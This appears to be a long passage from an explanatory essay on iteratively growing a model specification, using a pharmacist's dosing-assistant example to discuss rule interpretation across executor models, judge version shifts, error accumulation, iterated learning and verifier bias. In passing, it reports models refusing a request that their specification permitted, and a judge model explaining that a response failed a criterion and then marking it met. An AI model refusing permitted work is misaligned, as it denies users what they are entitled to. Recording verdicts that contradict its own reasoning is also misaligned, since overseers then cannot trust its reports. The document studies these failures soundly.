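The pharmacist also has to review the later cases that relied on her original judgment. If the executor used the nurse's case as a precedent for twelve others, random audits of the pool might find some of them, but she can reliably find all twelve only if the system recorded which precedents each judgment relied on.

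## Do different models read the same rules alike?

The assistant may behave differently when another model applies the pharmacist's rules, even with a full record of every revision. A list of rules doesn't settle which rules apply to a case, which one prevails when two conflict, or what the vague words mean, so the model applying them has to fill these gaps.

Suppose a nurse asks for the usual dose of an antibiotic for a child without giving the child's weight, and the specification contains the rules "ask for the weight before giving a child's dose", "answer professionals directly" and "settle the question in one reply where possible". An executor that follows the majority of the rules answers her, because two of the three favor answering. An executor that applies the rules in order asks for the weight if the weight rule comes first. An executor that weighs the rules against each other could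 do either. Nothing in the list makes any of these executors wrong.

### Five ways to apply one list

Clifford and colleagues measured how often such choices change the result. They used six models and three sets of preference pairs: AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, a collection of conversations that often touch on social and ethical questions. In each of the 18 combinations, the discoverer proposed rules, much as in Inverse Constitutional AI. For each rule separately, the annotator voted for the response that followed it better or marked the rule as not applicable. A program then picked 30 rules one at a time, each time adding the rule that most improved a majority vote on the training pairs.

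Five executors used these rules to predict the preferred response in held-out pairs. One was a model judge, which received the text of the rules and both responses. The other four were fixed procedures that received only the annotator's votes. A majority vote counts the votes, and a priority vote follows the applicable rule with the best record. A decision tree branches on one vote at a time, and LightGBM adds up the outputs of many such trees. The refined rules in the table come from ICAI+, the refinement procedure that Clifford and colleagues propose.

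| Executor | Accuracy, original rules (%) | Accuracy, refined rules (%) | Agreement with judge, original rules (%) | Agreement with judge, refined rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 64.5 | 65.5 | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| LightGBM | 61.3 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 74.8 |

With the original rules, the judge and the majority vote chose the same response in 73.4% of the pairs. Two executors with these accuracies would have agreed on about 53% if their mistakes had been unrelated, so their mistakes were clearly related. But they still disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs, even though both used the same 30 rules.

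Some of that disagreement may be about single rules, because the judge interprets the text instead of using the annotator's votes. Comparing the majority vote with the priority vote is cleaner, since both start from the same votes. They agreed on 83.4% of the pairs, so changing how the votes were combined changed about one decision in six.

A company might prefer to write its procedure as a short flowchart, or small decision tree. This works for rules in a fixed order of priority, but not for weighing many rules against each other. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote over an odd number d of rules, which comes to 16,384 for 29 rules.

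### How ICAI+ refines the rules

ICAI+ changes only the way the discoverer finds rules. In most of the runs it worked as follows:

1. The program sets aside 100 labelled pairs from the training data.
2. The discoverer looks at sampled pairs and proposes candidate rules.
3. The annotator applies each candidate to the 100 pairs, one pair at a time, while the program keeps track of its coverage and accuracy.
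4. After 20 or 50 pairs, depending on the model and dataset, the program drops a candidate that has applied to almost none of them (fewer than 4% or 2%). Once a candidate has cast more than four votes, the program drops it if fewer than 55% are right.
5. If the accuracy lies between 55% and 65%, the discoverer rewrites the rule with a condition or an exception, and the new version goes through the same test.
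6. The process continues until 50 rules have survived.

The original rules for AlpacaEval included one that favored more specific hashtags. A refined rule for the same dataset favored concrete details about features, except when the user asked for brevity.

Refinement raised agreement between the majority vote and the judge from 73.4% to 78.4%. It raised the majority vote's accuracy by 3.9 points but the judge's by only 1.0, which is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. The contrast is sharper in one of the 18 combinations, DeepSeek v3.1 on Chatbot Arena. There, on held-out pairs, the average rule's coverage rose from 25% to 55% and its accuracy from 58.5% to 67.9%, while the judge's accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.7%.

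Clifford and colleagues suggest that the judge was already making up for the poor rules. It can ignore a useless rule about hashtags, supply a missing criterion and settle conflicts between rules according to its own preferences. A majority vote can do none of this, so it benefits more from better rules. If so, part of the judge's original accuracy did not come from the rules.

Rules that are good individually can also add little when combined. A second accurate rule that favors the same responses as the first changes no decisions, and a weaker rule can help outvote a better one. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy fell once a list had more than 20 to 30 rules. The labels probably limit accuracy too, since they come from many people who want different things, and no single list could reproduce all their choices.

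Lists of rules can also differ in content even when they score about equally well. On PRISM, the original rules found by DeepSeek v3.1 and by GPT-4o-mini gave almost equal accuracy (65.7% and 66.0%), but the first list emphasized relationships and understanding the user's concern, while the second favored inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice. This is another case of underdetermination, but here the model used to find the rules determines which of the fitting explanations a developer sees.

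### One rule, several readings

Models disagree about individual rules, even before the rules are combined. Clifford and colleagues took ten rules from each discoverer and had all six models annotate the same response pairs. Two models agreed on whether a rule applied 82.8% of the time. When both thought it applied, they agreed on which response it favored 72.2% of the time for the original rules and 73.0% for the refined ones, though the paper's introduction gives 73.0% for the original rules. A model that annotated the same pairs twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time.

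Guessing would produce 50% agreement, since there are only two responses to choose from. The 80.5% is more surprising because Clifford and colleagues had set the models' temperature to zero, which should make their output nearly repeatable. Roughly 20 of the 28 points of disagreement between models would therefore remain if the company never changed models. Both disagreement figures may be inflated because the instructions told the annotator to choose a response even when it was uncertain. Agreement also varied widely between pairs of models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed on 79.9% of the original rules' votes, while pairs that included the small GPT-5.4-nano agreed on 65% to 67%.

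A model can even interpret a rule correctly and record the opposite verdict. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a medical criterion that a response meets only if it asks no follow-up questions. Given a response made up entirely of follow-up questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that the response failed the criterion, then marked the criterion as met. A dosing specification has to define when asking is right and when it is wrong, which gives a model many chances to make this mistake.

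According to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a model's judgment of the same response on one rule also changes with the other rules it is judging at the same time. If that is common, each rule added to a specification can slightly change how the executor applies the old ones.

People also disagree when the rules don't cover a case. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes answers in a Thai bar exam on which three examiners and three models split. All six had noticed the same missing citation. One examiner marked strictly, the other two generously, and the models fell in between, because the marking rules didn't cover that kind of answer. Reading the rules more carefully would not have helped, so someone had to add to them.

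### Passing a concept from one model to another

In a loop, the executor labels new cases according to a rule, and the extractor must later recover the rule from the labels. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar setup without people. One model, the transmitter, gets an instruction such as "does this joke end with a surprise?" and labels a set of texts yes or no. A second model, the receiver, gets 30 texts with their labels and writes its best guess at the instruction. The transmitter then follows both instructions on new texts, and the program measures how much the two sets of labels have in common.

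The researchers did this for 1,270 concepts from eight mostly creative or qualitative fields, such as humor, peer review and news. They used fourteen open models with 1.2 to 73 billion parameters, and first improved the wording of each instruction with a search procedure. For comparison, they included rules that a program can check, such as "contains at least one question mark", and used the best models' success on those rules as the threshold. They then fitted a curve to each concept to show how recovery changed with model capability.

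| Group | Concepts | What happens with stronger models | Typical concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached | 321 | Recovery reaches the threshold | A joke's setup and punchline |
| Rising | 884 | Recovery is still improving at the strongest model | Whether a story's world is coherent |
| Bounded | 65 | Recovery levels off below the threshold | A comedian's voice |

Spangher and colleagues expect the rising concepts to become transmissible eventually, but this is an extrapolation. About 75% of all the concepts, including the bounded ones, are still below the threshold. The bounded concepts often depend on who wrote a text and for whom, which the text itself may not show. All 65 of them stayed below the threshold even with GPT-5.6, which is far stronger than the other models.

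Adding examples to the instruction barely helped. For 449 concepts, the researchers added two texts that the transmitter had labelled yes and two it had labelled no. The examples improved recovery by 0.006 bits with two of the larger models, where an evenly split yes-or-no label carries one bit, and slightly reduced it with three smaller models. About 40 concepts improved by more than the noise with each of the two larger models, but only four did so with both, about as many as expected by chance. For the bounded concepts, showing the receiver 90 labelled texts instead of 30 made no difference.

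This is discouraging for a method that relies on examples, though these were chosen at random from the transmitter's output. The pharmacist's cases contain judgments that the model might not have made, and she can pick ones that show where a rule stops applying. A dosing rule is also more like the checkable rules than like a comedian's voice, so it would be easier to pass on than "Don't sound patronizing."

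Another limit is that the measure uses no human labels, so a transmitter that applies a concept incorrectly but in a simple way can score well. For example, if the transmitter labels the longer jokes as surprising, the receiver can recover "longer than average" perfectly. Where human labels existed, better recovery tended to go with more accurate labels, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.68. The groups are also approximate, since 163 of the concepts had less than a 60% chance of landing in the same group when the researchers resampled the data.

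People don't find the same concepts hard as models do. The researchers found earlier studies of human agreement for 37 of the bounded concepts, and people agreed moderately or strongly on 28 of them. A rule can therefore be clear to two pharmacists and still be lost when one model passes it to another. In a smaller test, recovery fell from 0.052 to 0.040 bits when the receiver followed its reconstructed instruction itself instead of handing it back to the transmitter.

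### What disagreement revealed about a published specification

Disagreement between models can also help a developer find places where the text is unclear. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) base a test on this idea in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*.

The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs from it. For each pair, a model wrote a user's question that forces a choice between the two values, then two more versions in which the user leans strongly toward one value or the other. In one question, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. After the team removed refusals and incomplete attempts, more than 410,000 questions remained.

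Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the questions. For each question, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favoring it (6), and then placed the twelve real answers on that scale. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the twelve positions on whichever value divides the models more. Among about 300,000 sufficiently different questions, at least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. Since the team built the questions to create conflict, these figures don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use.

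Zhang and colleagues tested whether the disagreement was related to the written rules by checking the answers of five OpenAI models against the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole document and judged whether each answer complied, and the majority decided. When five models answer very differently, at least one of the answers should comply with a clear specification. If all five fail, the specification may be at fault.

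All five models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen questions and on 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The share rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest. The failures often involved two conflicting principles. For example, when a risky request could come from a legitimate researcher, refusing violates the instruction to assume good intentions, while answering violates the safety rules.

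Shared failures could also come from shared training, and the three judge models often disagreed about whether an answer complied with the document. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of answers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

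Models sometimes disagree about whether a response follows the same rules. In one case, a user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant wrote one that contained no false statements. o3 judged the response compliant for that reason, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out established theories violated the requirement to be factual. The paper attributes most such disagreements to different interpretations of the principles, not to oversights.

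Agreement doesn't guarantee that the rules are clear or that the models follow them. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Model Spec, the assistant should present perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion. A developer who looked only for disagreement would have missed this. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that raw agreement can also look high simply because one answer is common. If 95% of dosing questions call for an answer, two executors that always answer without asking for anything will agree perfectly.

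### Changing the executor between rounds

A company that grows a specification over a year will probably replace its executor at least once, since providers regularly withdraw old models. The change looks harmless because the written rules stay the same.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) used the same rubric to score the same machine learning proposals, changing only the version of the scoring model. Switching versions replaced 37% of the proposals in the top 30% for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Some proposals would change even if the same version scored everything twice, but repeated scores were fairly consistent.

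The new models were not reliably stricter. Qwen became more lenient, while the direction of Gemma's change was uncertain. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments on each. A uniform shift in strictness is easy to correct by moving the threshold, but if the order of the proposals changes, no adjustment to the old scores can reproduce the new ones. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, also found that updates changed the models' severity, and that the size and direction of the change varied even within one model family.

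The pharmacist's latest version of the dosing assistant's rule is "if the patient is a child and the message doesn't give the child's own weight, ask for it, whoever is asking". Suppose the old executor counts everyone under 18 as a child and accepts only a current weight, while the new one counts only patients under 12 and also accepts an old weight or an estimate.

| New question | Old executor | New executor |
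|---|---|---|
| A grandfather asks about a four-year-old and gives no weight | ask | ask |
| A father asks about a 15-year-old and gives no weight | ask | answer |
| A mother says her six-year-old weighed 20 kilos a year ago | ask | answer |
| A nurse says an eight-year-old is of average weight | ask | answer |
| A babysitter gives a five-year-old's current weight | answer | answer |

If every child in the 47 test cases is under 12 and every stated weight is current, both executors match the pharmacist on every case, so the retest passes even though the assistant now gives doses in situations where it used to ask.

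In the next round, the new executor decides a batch of cases about teenagers and estimated weights, and these join the pool. The extractor uses them to write the rule "ask for the weight if the patient is under 12 and the message gives no indication of it". Going back to the old executor would no longer restore the old behavior, because the new reading is now written into the rules.

One response is to rewrite the unclear phrases until the models agree. Han and Kim tried this with five judge models. They found the clauses of a rubric on which the judges disagreed most and had one of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them, without using any human labels. On a set of news summaries, agreement between the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. Rewriting the same number of other clauses had almost no effect. But the judges' agreement with human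 experts did not detectably change, and on two other datasets neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

A model that rewrites "child" as "under 12" makes the rule clearer, but the pharmacist may have meant a different age. Han and Kim therefore recommend using disagreement between models to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to resolve them. Before changing executors, the company could run the old and new ones on the same new questions and send the pharmacist only those on which they differ. In the table, she would decide only the cases of the 15-year-old, the year-old weight measurement and the child of average weight.

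## Why do errors grow, and when can a verifier stop them?

Even a company that never changes its executor will get some judgments wrong in every round, and uncorrected mistakes help produce more.

### A simple model of the pool

Simple arithmetic shows how fast the errors can build up. The model and its rates are invented and don't come from any study. Each round rewrites the whole pool, working only from the previous round's output. It spoils a share s of the sound items, and a wrong item stays wrong. A share 1 − s of the sound items therefore survives one round and (1 − s)^t survives t rounds, so the wrong share after t rounds is

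1 − (1 − s)^t

If s is 2%, the sound share of the pool falls to 0.98^10 = 0.82 after ten rounds and 0.98^50 = 0.36 after fifty, so 18% and then 64% of the pool is wrong. Each round looks fine on its own because it leaves 98% of the sound items intact.

Now suppose verified seed cases make up 20% of each round's input, and the rest comes from the last round's output. If a share w of that output was wrong, 0.8w of the input is wrong. The round then introduces errors into 2% of the correct input, so the new wrong share is 0.8w + 0.02(1 − 0.8w), or 0.02 + 0.784w. The wrong share stops changing when w = 0.02/0.216, which is about 9%.

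Holding the seed at 20% gets harder as the pool grows. The pharmacist's 40 cases make up 20% of a pool of 200 but only 10% of a pool of 400, and at 10% the errors level off near 17%. The company could count each seed case several times to raise the seed's share, but repeating a case adds no new information.

A verifier can do better. Suppose there is no seed in the input, but after each round a verifier removes 80% of the wrong items and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. Let o be the number of wrong items per sound item. The round changes o to (o + 0.02)/0.98, and the verifier multiplies the result by 0.2/0.9, since it keeps 20% of the wrong items and 90% of the sound ones. o stops changing at 0.0059, when about 0.6% of the pool is wrong. At that point the verifier discards about 12% of each round's output, and more than four-fifths of what it discards is sound.

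All this assumes that every wrong item has the same chance of being caught. Suppose the verifier can't detect a quarter of the new errors and treats them like sound items. In the dosing pool, these might be cases where a mother gives her own weight and the verifier checks only that the message contains a weight. The verifier removes 10% of these errors and 10% of the sound items, so the ratio of these errors to sound items grows exactly as it would without a verifier.

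| Round | No check (% wrong) | 20% seed (% wrong) | Verifier (% wrong) | Verifier blind to a quarter of new errors (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 18.3 | 8.4 | 0.6 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 63.6 | 9.3 | 0.6 | 30.6 |

A verifier's average catch rate can hide this problem. The partly blind verifier removes 62.5% of the wrong items in the first round, but the pool still reaches 31% wrong after fifty rounds. A verifier that removed 62.5% of every kind of error would hold the pool at 1.5% wrong indefinitely. Seed cases help because they dilute every kind of error, including those the verifier can't detect. With 20% seed cases and the partly blind verifier, the wrong share levels off near 3%.

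### Where the errors lead

The error model predicts how many items will be wrong but not what the errors will be. A language model's mistakes are unlikely to be random, because it will tend to misread cases in line with its existing biases.

Iterated learning is a model of language change in which each person learns a language from the previous learner's utterances, then produces the utterances from which the next person learns. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses chains of learners who all start with the same prior over possible languages. Each learner hears some examples, updates the prior by Bayes' rule, and picks a language at random in proportion to its posterior probability. After enough learners, the probability that the next one speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability, regardless of which language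 the first learner heard.

The chain converges to the prior because every learner applies the prior again, while the first examples enter only once. The proof starts from a population whose languages already follow the prior. Their utterances occur with exactly the probabilities used in Bayes' rule, so learners who sample from their posteriors reproduce the prior, as does each later generation. Any other starting distribution moves towards the prior, as long as the chain can get from every language to every other.

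This example uses two rules and invented figures. The seed set shows that the assistant should ask nurses for a patient's kidney function. The model's prior gives this rule a weight of 0.2 and gives 0.8 to a rule of answering professionals directly. Each round passes one example to the next, and that example fits the rule used to generate it 90% of the time.

A learner who sees an example that fits the seed's rule gives that rule a probability of (0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69. After an example that fits the other rule, the probability is 0.03. If the last learner held the seed's rule, the next one holds it with probability 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.63. If the last learner held the other rule, that probability is 0.1 × 0.69 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.09. Repeating this step gives a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.532^t that the learner holds the seed's rule after t rounds, where 0.532 is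 the difference between the last two probabilities before rounding.

| Round | Seed's rule held, starting from the seed's rule | Seed's rule held, starting from the other rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Many | 0.20 | 0.20 |

By round 5, it hardly matters which rule the pharmacist's cases supported. Passing on three examples per round instead of one slows the loss. The probability that the seed's rule survives is then 0.59 after five rounds, but it is back to 0.20 after fifty.

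The result changes if learners always choose the most probable rule, as a model might when set to give its most likely answer. Griffiths and Kalish found that the outcome then depends on both the prior and how much information each learner passes on. In the two-rule case, one example is enough to outweigh the prior, so the learner copies whichever rule the example fits and the chain ends up evenly split between the two rules. But if the seed's rule had a prior weight below 0.1, one example could not outweigh the prior, and the rule would disappear in the first round.

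### Keeping the seed in view

The proof assumes that each learner sees only its predecessor's output. This assumption fails when every round also receives the original verified examples.

By the same mathematics, seeing the seed every time is equivalent to starting each time with a prior already updated on the seed, so the chain converges to that updated prior. In the two-rule case, one fixed seed example that fits the seed's rule raises the rule's long-run probability from 0.20 to 0.69, and two raise it to 0.95.

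This is a strong argument for showing the extractor the seed set in every round, but it also implies that, in the long run, the chain settles on what a single learner would have concluded from the seed alone. The pharmacist's original 40 cases fit the parent rule as well as the child rule, so even if the extractor saw them every round, the choice of rule would depend on the model's prior.

Chazelle and Wang (2016) describe another way out in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*. They keep the chain as it is but let each learner receive slightly more examples than the one before. The starting rule then survives at any later point with probability at least 1 − ε if learner t receives

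(4/d²) × ln(nt/(εp))

examples, where n is the number of possible rules, p is the prior weight of the starting rule, and d measures how different its examples look from those of its nearest rival. In the two-rule case, a 95% chance of survival takes 34 examples in the first round, 48 in the tenth and 62 in the hundredth.

These numbers are manageable because the two rules disagree about every case. If they disagreed about only one question in a hundred, the first round alone would need about 2,650 examples. Passing on a rare exception therefore takes many more examples than passing on a common rule, at least when the examples are a random sample. The method also preserves whatever the chain started with, including any mistake in the first extraction.

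A third possibility is to pass on how plausible each hypothesis is, instead of passing on examples. Beppu and Griffiths (2009; abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography) concluded from mathematical analysis and experiments on people that knowledge can build up over generations when learners tell each other how plausible the different hypotheses are, but not when they only watch what earlier learners do. For the dosing assistant, this would mean giving the next round both the child rule and the parent rule, with the evidence for each, instead of a batch of cases decided under one of them.

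### Chains of language models

Chazelle and Wang describe an experiment that shows the effect clearly in people. Each participant saw a cloud of points, redrew it from memory and passed the drawing on. The first cloud lay along a falling line, but after nine people it lay along a rising one.

Language models do something similar. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran chains in which GPT-4 learned only from its prompt. In one task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads. A program used that estimate to simulate ten more flips, which went into the next prompt. The chains started with coins that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, but drifted until most estimates were close to 0% or 100%.

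Each experiment used 100 chains of 12 rounds. The researchers estimated that the answers settled into a stable distribution after 1 to 11 rounds, depending on the task. Zhu and Griffiths wanted this because they were using the chains to find out what GPT-4 assumes about coins, lifespans or baking times. A company growing a specification would want to avoid it. The study is relevant because the model's weights never changed, as they don't when an extractor reads a pool of cases. But the answers were numbers, and the program that produced the new data followed a known formula, whereas an executor makes its own mistakes.

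*Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that iterated learning gradually amplifies subtle biases in language models. The paper argues that the content slowly adapts to models' preferences and becomes less suited to people.

When the model also trains on its own output, researchers call the gradual decline model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Guo, Wu and Yiu connect it to iterated learning. They had a model write 50,000 passages, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated this for ten generations. Because they started from the same model each time, only the text could pass changes from one generation to the next.

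They measured, among other things, how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score is a correlation, and human-written text scores 0.43.

| Filter after each generation | At the start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Best 70%, as judged by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Keeping a random 70% of the text didn't help, with a score of 0.33 at generation 10. The filter has to select for quality, because reducing the amount of text isn't enough. The influence of the seed text also disappeared over the generations. When the seed was artificial, perfectly regular text, the score started at 0.52 and still fell to 0.33.

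The score rose for three generations before it fell, so a developer who checked only the early rounds would have seen improvement. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter, and by the third generation "wrung" had become "wringed". Like irregular verbs, the exceptions in a dosing specification are at risk because few cases support them and a simpler general rule is always available.

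The quality filter reduced the decline in irregular verb forms from 43% to about 15%. Guo and colleagues ran each condition five times with 7-billion-parameter models. They describe the link to Griffiths and Kalish's theorem as a structural correspondence, not a proof.

### Seeded iterated learning

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) used iterated learning as an early remedy for drift in pairs of models that learn to cooperate by exchanging messages. One model translated French into English, and the other translated that English into German. When the researchers rewarded the pair only for good German, the English turned into a private code, with repeated words and invented ones such as "acacgame".

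The method alternates between two copies of the pair, a teacher and a student. The teacher starts as a copy of the student and trains for a while on the German task. It then translates a set of French sentences into English, and the student trains on those translations for a limited number of steps. The student then becomes the next teacher. Because the student's training is short, it picks up the teacher's regular patterns more easily than its oddities.

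Quality here means the BLEU score, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a reference. Ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level. When Lu and colleagues switched from the alternation to ordinary training partway through, the English immediately began to get worse.

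Despite its name, the method's seed is the pretrained student, which already writes ordinary English, and not a set of verified examples. The method therefore works by pulling the language back towards the student's prior, which is desirable when the developer wants to keep that prior as the standard. If a company's policy departs from common practice, the same pull would remove the policy.

One comparison method kept training on the original human translations alongside the German task, which is the closest equivalent to keeping verified examples. With enough weight on those translations, it preserved English slightly better than seeded iterated learning, by up to 1.2 points, but scored 0.9 to 3.6 points lower on German. A developer who keeps a specification close to its seed will probably face a similar trade-off, with less drift but slower progress on new cases.

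### A verifier pulls the pool towards its own view

The arithmetic above assumes that the verifier either detects an error or misses it. Real verifiers also have biases, and *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works out the consequences.

They studied linear regression, in which an output y is a weighted sum of inputs x plus noise, and the task is to estimate the weights, θ. A small set of real data gives a first estimate. The estimate then generates synthetic data, the verifier filters the data, and the next estimate uses only what survives. The verifier has its own idea of the weights, θ_c, and accepts a data point if

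|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

The left side is the gap between the output and what the verifier expected. On the right, r is the verifier's estimate of how far the true weights might be from θ_c, ‖x‖ is the size of the inputs, and σ_c allows for noise. The verifier only answers yes or no. It needn't be able to state θ_c or r, just as the pharmacist can judge a reply without stating a rule.

Filtering reduces variance, the part of the error that comes from chance in the original sample. If a small sample gave an extreme estimate, the synthetic data will be extreme too, and the verifier rejects the worst of it. But filtering also adds bias, because the surviving data are skewed towards θ_c. Yi and colleagues prove that one round improves the estimate when the verifier is accurate enough and there is plenty of synthetic data.

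Over many rounds, the verifier's bias comes to dominate, and the estimate converges to θ_c as long as the amount of synthetic data per round keeps growing. A stricter verifier only speeds up this convergence. If θ_c equals the true value, the estimate keeps improving, though even a perfect verifier needs several rounds. Otherwise, the early gains stop and may reverse.

An example with a single number shows the reversal. Suppose the right dose of an invented drug is 10 milligrams per kilo, and a few real records give an estimate of 9.5. In each round, the model writes a very large number of records scattered around its estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier's estimate is 11, and it accepts any record from 9 to 13. The average of the accepted records becomes the model's next estimate.

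| Round | Estimate (mg per kilo) | Distance from the right dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 10.29 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 10.47 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 10.69 | 0.69 |
| Many | 11.00 | 1.00 |

The verifier never accepts an absurd record, and the first round removes nearly all the error. After that, each round makes the estimate worse, and by round 5 it is less accurate than the estimate from the company's original records. Without a verifier, larger samples could keep the random error within bounds, but the average estimate would stay at 9.5 instead of moving closer to 10.

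The experiments fit the theory. In a simulated regression with a biased verifier, the estimate ended up at the verifier's weights instead of the true ones after sixty rounds. Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits. In each of forty rounds, a second model kept the 10% of generated digits it judged most realistic. The quality score, where lower is better, improved to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. Without filtering, the images became much worse. With weaker verifiers, trained on fewer real images, quality plateaued early or declined.

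In a third experiment, a small language model summarized news articles, and the filter kept the 12.5% of summaries most similar to human-written ones. The summaries improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while unfiltered training produced no real gain.

In all three cases, the verifier had information that the generator lacked. The best verifier of digits had access to 120 times as many real images as the generator started with, and the summary filter had access to the human answers. The loop transferred that information to the generator, so these results give no reason to expect improvement when a company uses the same model as executor and verifier. The pharmacist has knowledge that the model lacks. She would still pull the rules towards her own view of dosing, but that is largely the aim for this specification.

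### How good does selection have to be?

If a verifier's mistakes were scattered at random, it could be surprisingly poor and still stop errors from growing. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind *Case Repositories*) studies a model that labels examples as one of two classes and gets a share p of them wrong. A verifier keeps a share φ of the correctly labelled examples and a share ψ of the incorrectly labelled ones, and a new model trains on what is left.

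With unlimited data, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and perfectly wrong if p is above it. The formula marks the point where right and wrong labels are equally common among the survivors, which is where (1 − p)φ = pψ. With no filter, p* is 50%. With the verifier from the pool model, which keeps 90% of right items and 20% of wrong ones, it is 82%. In theory, the labels could be wrong four times out of five and the new model would still learn the right answer.

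This is far too optimistic for a specification. The theorem concerns a model that trains on the pool and can average out the pool's errors. In a specification, the pool is part of the product, and a wrong case left in it can serve as a precedent.

The second reason is that an executor's errors cluster. Yi and colleagues criticize the theorem's setting for treating synthetic mistakes as mere label noise. An executor with the rule "ask for more information before giving any dose" answers every nurse wrongly, so p is 100% among the nurses' cases, even though the whole pool might be 95% correct. That exceeds p* whenever the verifier lets even a few wrong answers through.

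The experiments in *Beyond Model Collapse* support a more modest conclusion, that models often produce good answers they can't pick out. A model trained to calculate properties of matrices was right to within 1% on 20.2% of problems when it gave a single answer. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the one it rated most likely was right only 19.2% of the time. An extractor that writes twenty candidate rules may likewise include the right one without ranking it first, so it is worth testing more than the top-ranked one.

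A stronger model doesn't always make a better verifier. When Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues filtered summaries written by Llama-2, selection by the newer Llama-3 gave worse results than selection by Llama-2 itself. The estimated breakdown point p* tracked the final results closely. A company choosing between verifiers should therefore use its own verified cases to measure how many right and wrong answers each one keeps, instead of relying on general rankings.

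### Replacing or accumulating

In the first model, each round's output replaced the last, as most of the early work on model collapse also assumed. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur if developers keep the real data and every batch of synthetic data and train on all of it.

The pool model shows a similar benefit. Suppose each round adds a new batch the same size as the seed set and leaves the existing items unchanged. The new batch has the pool's current error rate, plus errors in 2% of the items that would otherwise be sound. After round t, the new batch is one of t + 1 equal batches, so the pool's sound share falls by only 0.02/(t + 1) of its previous value.

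| Round | Replacing (% wrong) | Accumulating (% wrong) | Seed's share of the accumulated pool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3 | 4.0 | 9 |
| 50 | 63.6 | 6.8 | 2 |

Most of the benefit of accumulation comes from older batches, which had fewer chances to pick up errors. Errors still grow, but more and more slowly. Accumulation also preserves old mistakes. The seed's share of the pool shrinks every round, so agreement with the whole pool becomes a weaker check.

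Later papers are less optimistic. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation brings in so much synthetic data that the final model does worse than one trained on the real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports another team's finding that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and that fresh real data may be needed in every round. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since an error that stops growing can still be larger than it was at the start. For the dosing assistant, fresh real data would mean new questions from actual users that the pharmacist has judged herself.

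### From trained models to written rules

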